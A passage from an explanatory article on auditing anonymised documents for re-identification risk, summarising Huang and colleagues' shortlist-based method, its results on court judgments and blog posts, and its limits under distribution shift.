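The hospital sorts the 100 scores and takes the 96th smallest as its cutoff. For a new note, it calculates the score each patient would have if the note were about them, and shortlists every patient whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new note resembles the first 100, the correct patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so the chance that the shortlist includes that patient is at least 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds even if the attack's probabilities are poor, though a poor attack will produce longer shortlists.

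Huang and colleagues tried this on 1,268 European court judgments. They varied what the attacker knew about each case and tested a stricter release with quasi-identifiers removed.

| Attacker's information on each case | First guess right | Median shortlist | Stricter release: first guess right | Stricter release: median shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic metadata | 5.2% | 1,268 | 0.3% | 1,268 |
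| Keywords | 97.3% | 1 | 87.2% | 4 |
| Text from the case | 99.4% | 1 | 96.4% | 1 |

With only metadata, the attacker could not rule anyone out, but with text from the case he nearly always found the right person, even after the stricter masking.

### What a long shortlist can hide

An attacker's first guess can be right far more often than the length of the shortlist suggests. In the stricter release, the keyword attack had a median shortlist of four names, but its first guess was right 87% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from four. The gap was wider in a test on descriptions of fictional people with about 400 candidates, where the median shortlist had about 170 names and the first guess was right half the time. The shortlist has to include the right person for 95% of documents, so the hardest documents can make it longer for all the others.

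Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the length of the shortlist is not the probability of re-identification. But they suggest that publishers withhold documents whose shortlists fall below some minimum length, and mention that Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven. A hospital that released every note with at least eleven names on its shortlist could release many whose patients an attacker would identify on the first guess. It would do better to also check how often the first guess is correct.

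The 95% is also an average over documents, so it may not hold for the radiologist's note in particular. Unusual notes like hers are the most likely to differ from the 100 used to set the cutoff.

The guarantee holds only if the right person is among the candidates and the attacker uses the same model, instructions and outside data as in the audit. In a test on blog posts, Huang and colleagues set the cutoff for an attacker with ten other posts by each author, then tested it on an attacker with only one per author. The shortlists included the right author 83.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

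A hospital would worry more about the opposite change, where a real attacker has better data than the simulated one and can narrow the candidates further than the audit suggests. Huang and colleagues report only shift tests that made the attack harder, so their results can't be used to estimate how large this error could be. They recommend auditing against several kinds of attacker and repeating the audit whenever tools or outside data change.

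Simple software that compares words can rank the candidates in an audit of trillions of tokens, so computing time would not necessarily prevent one. Finding the candidates is harder, because the writer of an anonymous web page could be almost anyone, whereas a hospital has a list of its patients. A corpus builder could audit a sample of pages by known authors, but people who sign their posts probably write differently from people who don't, so the audit's guarantee might not apply to anonymous pages.

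The audit can show when public information makes a document risky, though it does not protect anyone by itself. For descriptions of famous people, adding clues from a language model shortened the median shortlist from 120 names to 90. The clues made almost no difference for the fictional people, since no information about them existed outside the text. Given such a result, the hospital could withhold the radiologist's note or remove more from it. But if the simulated attacker has no access to the newspaper that reported her father's death, the audit will miss that connection.
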